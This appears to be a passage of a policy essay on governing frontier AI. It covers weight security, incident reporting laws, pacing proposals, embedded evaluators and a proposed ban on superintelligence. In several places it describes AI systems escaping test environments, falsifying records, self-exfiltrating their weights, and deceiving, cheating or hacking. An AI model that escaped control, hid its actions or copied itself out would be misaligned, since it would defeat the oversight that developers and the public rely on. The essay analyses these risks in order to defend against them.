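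*AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason to the one they give. It argues that AI is very unusual, and that the West can't risk slowing its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* takes a middle position. It favours openness where people can manage the risks, and public investment in preparing for misuse.

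The middle position seems right, provided that each model is judged separately. A small open model that writes persuasive text adds little to what propagandists already have. Releasing a model that had broken out of its test environment and tried to falsify the records would be much harder to justify. But if open models really are only months behind, one country's refusal to release such a model would not keep similar ones out of circulation for long unless the other countries that can build them agreed to restrict them too.

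### Measures that help against several threats

People who disagree about open weights can still support many of the same policies. Narayanan and Kapoor list several "no regret" policies that would be worthwhile however AI develops, including early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI.

Securing the weights of unreleased models helps prevent both theft and escape by the models themselves. A criminal gang that stole a model like Mythos Preview could remove its safeguards, and a foreign army could use it without the developer's permission. A misaligned model might try to copy its own weights to computers its developer doesn't control. Limiting who can access the weights and setting alarms for large outgoing transfers would make both harder. But an AI agent already working inside the company may have valid credentials, so defenses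 designed only to keep outsiders out won't be enough.

Incident reporting lets people compare what different victims and developers have seen. In July, a shared reporting office might have connected the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's tests sooner. California now has the beginnings of such an office. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

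But the law's definition of an incident has large gaps. Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model qualify only if they result in death or injury. By then, a thief could have copied the weights anywhere. The July attack injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under the clause on models that deceive their developers to get around controls. That clause excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test measured hacking, not deception, so the exclusion may not apply, but lawyers could dispute this.

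The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. Secrecy may encourage companies to be candid, but it makes it harder for other developers to learn from the details. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline could help in a military crisis too, if each side could quickly tell the other that an intrusion came from a runaway agent and was not an attack.

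Outside evaluators can check a developer's safeguards against criminals and look for signs of misalignment in the same visit. Better software security helps against even more threats, because fixing a flaw keeps out spies, thieves and runaway AI agents. Neither measure would stop voters from believing fake videos or give military officers more time to check targets.

### Pacing the frontier

Most of the prominent proposals of 2026 address loss of control. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide, and says it focuses on minimising existential risk.

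In September, Amodei argued for slowing down because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He said this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people can understand and control the results. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites some evidence of this speed-up, a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

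Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. Amodei believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, but it depends on whether developers spend the time on safety and whether the lessons still apply to more capable systems.

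The November essay proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of 14 days.

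The difference could be large. Suppose a company takes 120 days to produce each new generation of models, and the waiting period adds its full length to that. The company would produce about 3 generations a year with no wait, 2.7 with a 14-day wait and 1.7 with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models, partly to work on alignment. The transfer may matter more than the delay, since a six-week pause would not by itself make a model safer. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused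 For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, one company, or even one country, would probably gain little time by slowing down alone.

Critics doubt both Amodei's motives and the strength of the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive called for it to slow down. A limit on all companies could help the leader stay ahead. This is a good reason for governments to set the limit, but it doesn't justify having no limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate"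 and argues that by racing ahead to set an example, the company also encourages others to race.

Pacing would also help against some threats other than takeover. Hospitals and water companies, for example, would have longer to repair their software before hackers got better models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A speed limit is hard to enforce if no one outside the company knows what it is doing. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who can examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

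This proposal addresses a weakness that the July attack exposed, when OpenAI's managers restarted tests without understanding a problem that one of the company's teams had already noticed. An evaluator who could talk to both the managers and the team might have raised the alarm. But a few people can't follow tens of thousands of agents, and if they rely on AI to sort the records, they have to trust that AI.

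Evaluators also need some power to act on what they find. If they can only publish a report, a company under commercial pressure may ignore it. Bank supervisors have influence because a regulator backs them. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier developer, which would at least prevent a company from dismissing them when they became inconvenient.

### Banning superintelligence

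Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Sanders referred to the Hugging Face attack when they announced their bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

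The bill directly targets takeover. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. But it also includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It is unclear how many domains count as a broad range, and some people would say existing models already qualify.

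The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" characteristic, one that could lead to superintelligence. Reason points out that one of the six listed characteristics is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research. Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Banning models with that ability to prevent a takeover could make ordinary hacking worse, because defenders could lose tools they use to find flaws while criminals abroad kept their copies of open models.

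Supporters can reply that the bill needs a broad definition because, if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, it is safer to stop well short of it than to wait for a clear boundary. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Amodei objects that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but a ban that covered only the United States would leave other countries free to continue. Cappelletti says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

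### One agenda or several?

Treating all of these threats as parts of one AI safety agenda has good reasons behind it. Many of the tools are the same, as Ngo argued about software that monitors both users and models. Governments have few specialists, and one office that understands frontier models could advise the police, the power companies and the army. A broad agenda can also attract more supporters. Parents worried about chatbots, workers worried about their jobs and researchers worried about extinction might all vote for stricter rules on AI companies, though none of these groups is large enough to pass a law alone.

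A coalition can win a law that does nothing for some of its members. If Congress required labels on deepfakes and called the law an AI safety act, politicians could say they had dealt with AI, even though people worried about takeover would have gained nothing. Similarly, a law that covered only the training of frontier models could do nothing for fraud victims.

A broad bill also gives negotiators more to trade. One dispute is over preemption, which would stop American states from passing their own AI laws. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees for frontier models, but is open to preemption on issues such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety. Someone whose main concern is deepfakes might prefer to keep state laws on those and accept preemption on frontier models.

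Narayanan and Kapoor argue that compromise is unlikely to work where a defence against one threat makes another worse, as with open weights. A government that wants to stop a superintelligence may try to give control of AI to a few closely watched companies, while one that fears an AI-assisted dictatorship would want to spread that control more widely.

A narrower bill may sometimes get more votes. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and thought it might win some Republican support, according to Reason. To pass such a bill, legislators would have to agree on only one threat, though fraud, disinformation and military targeting would be left to other laws.
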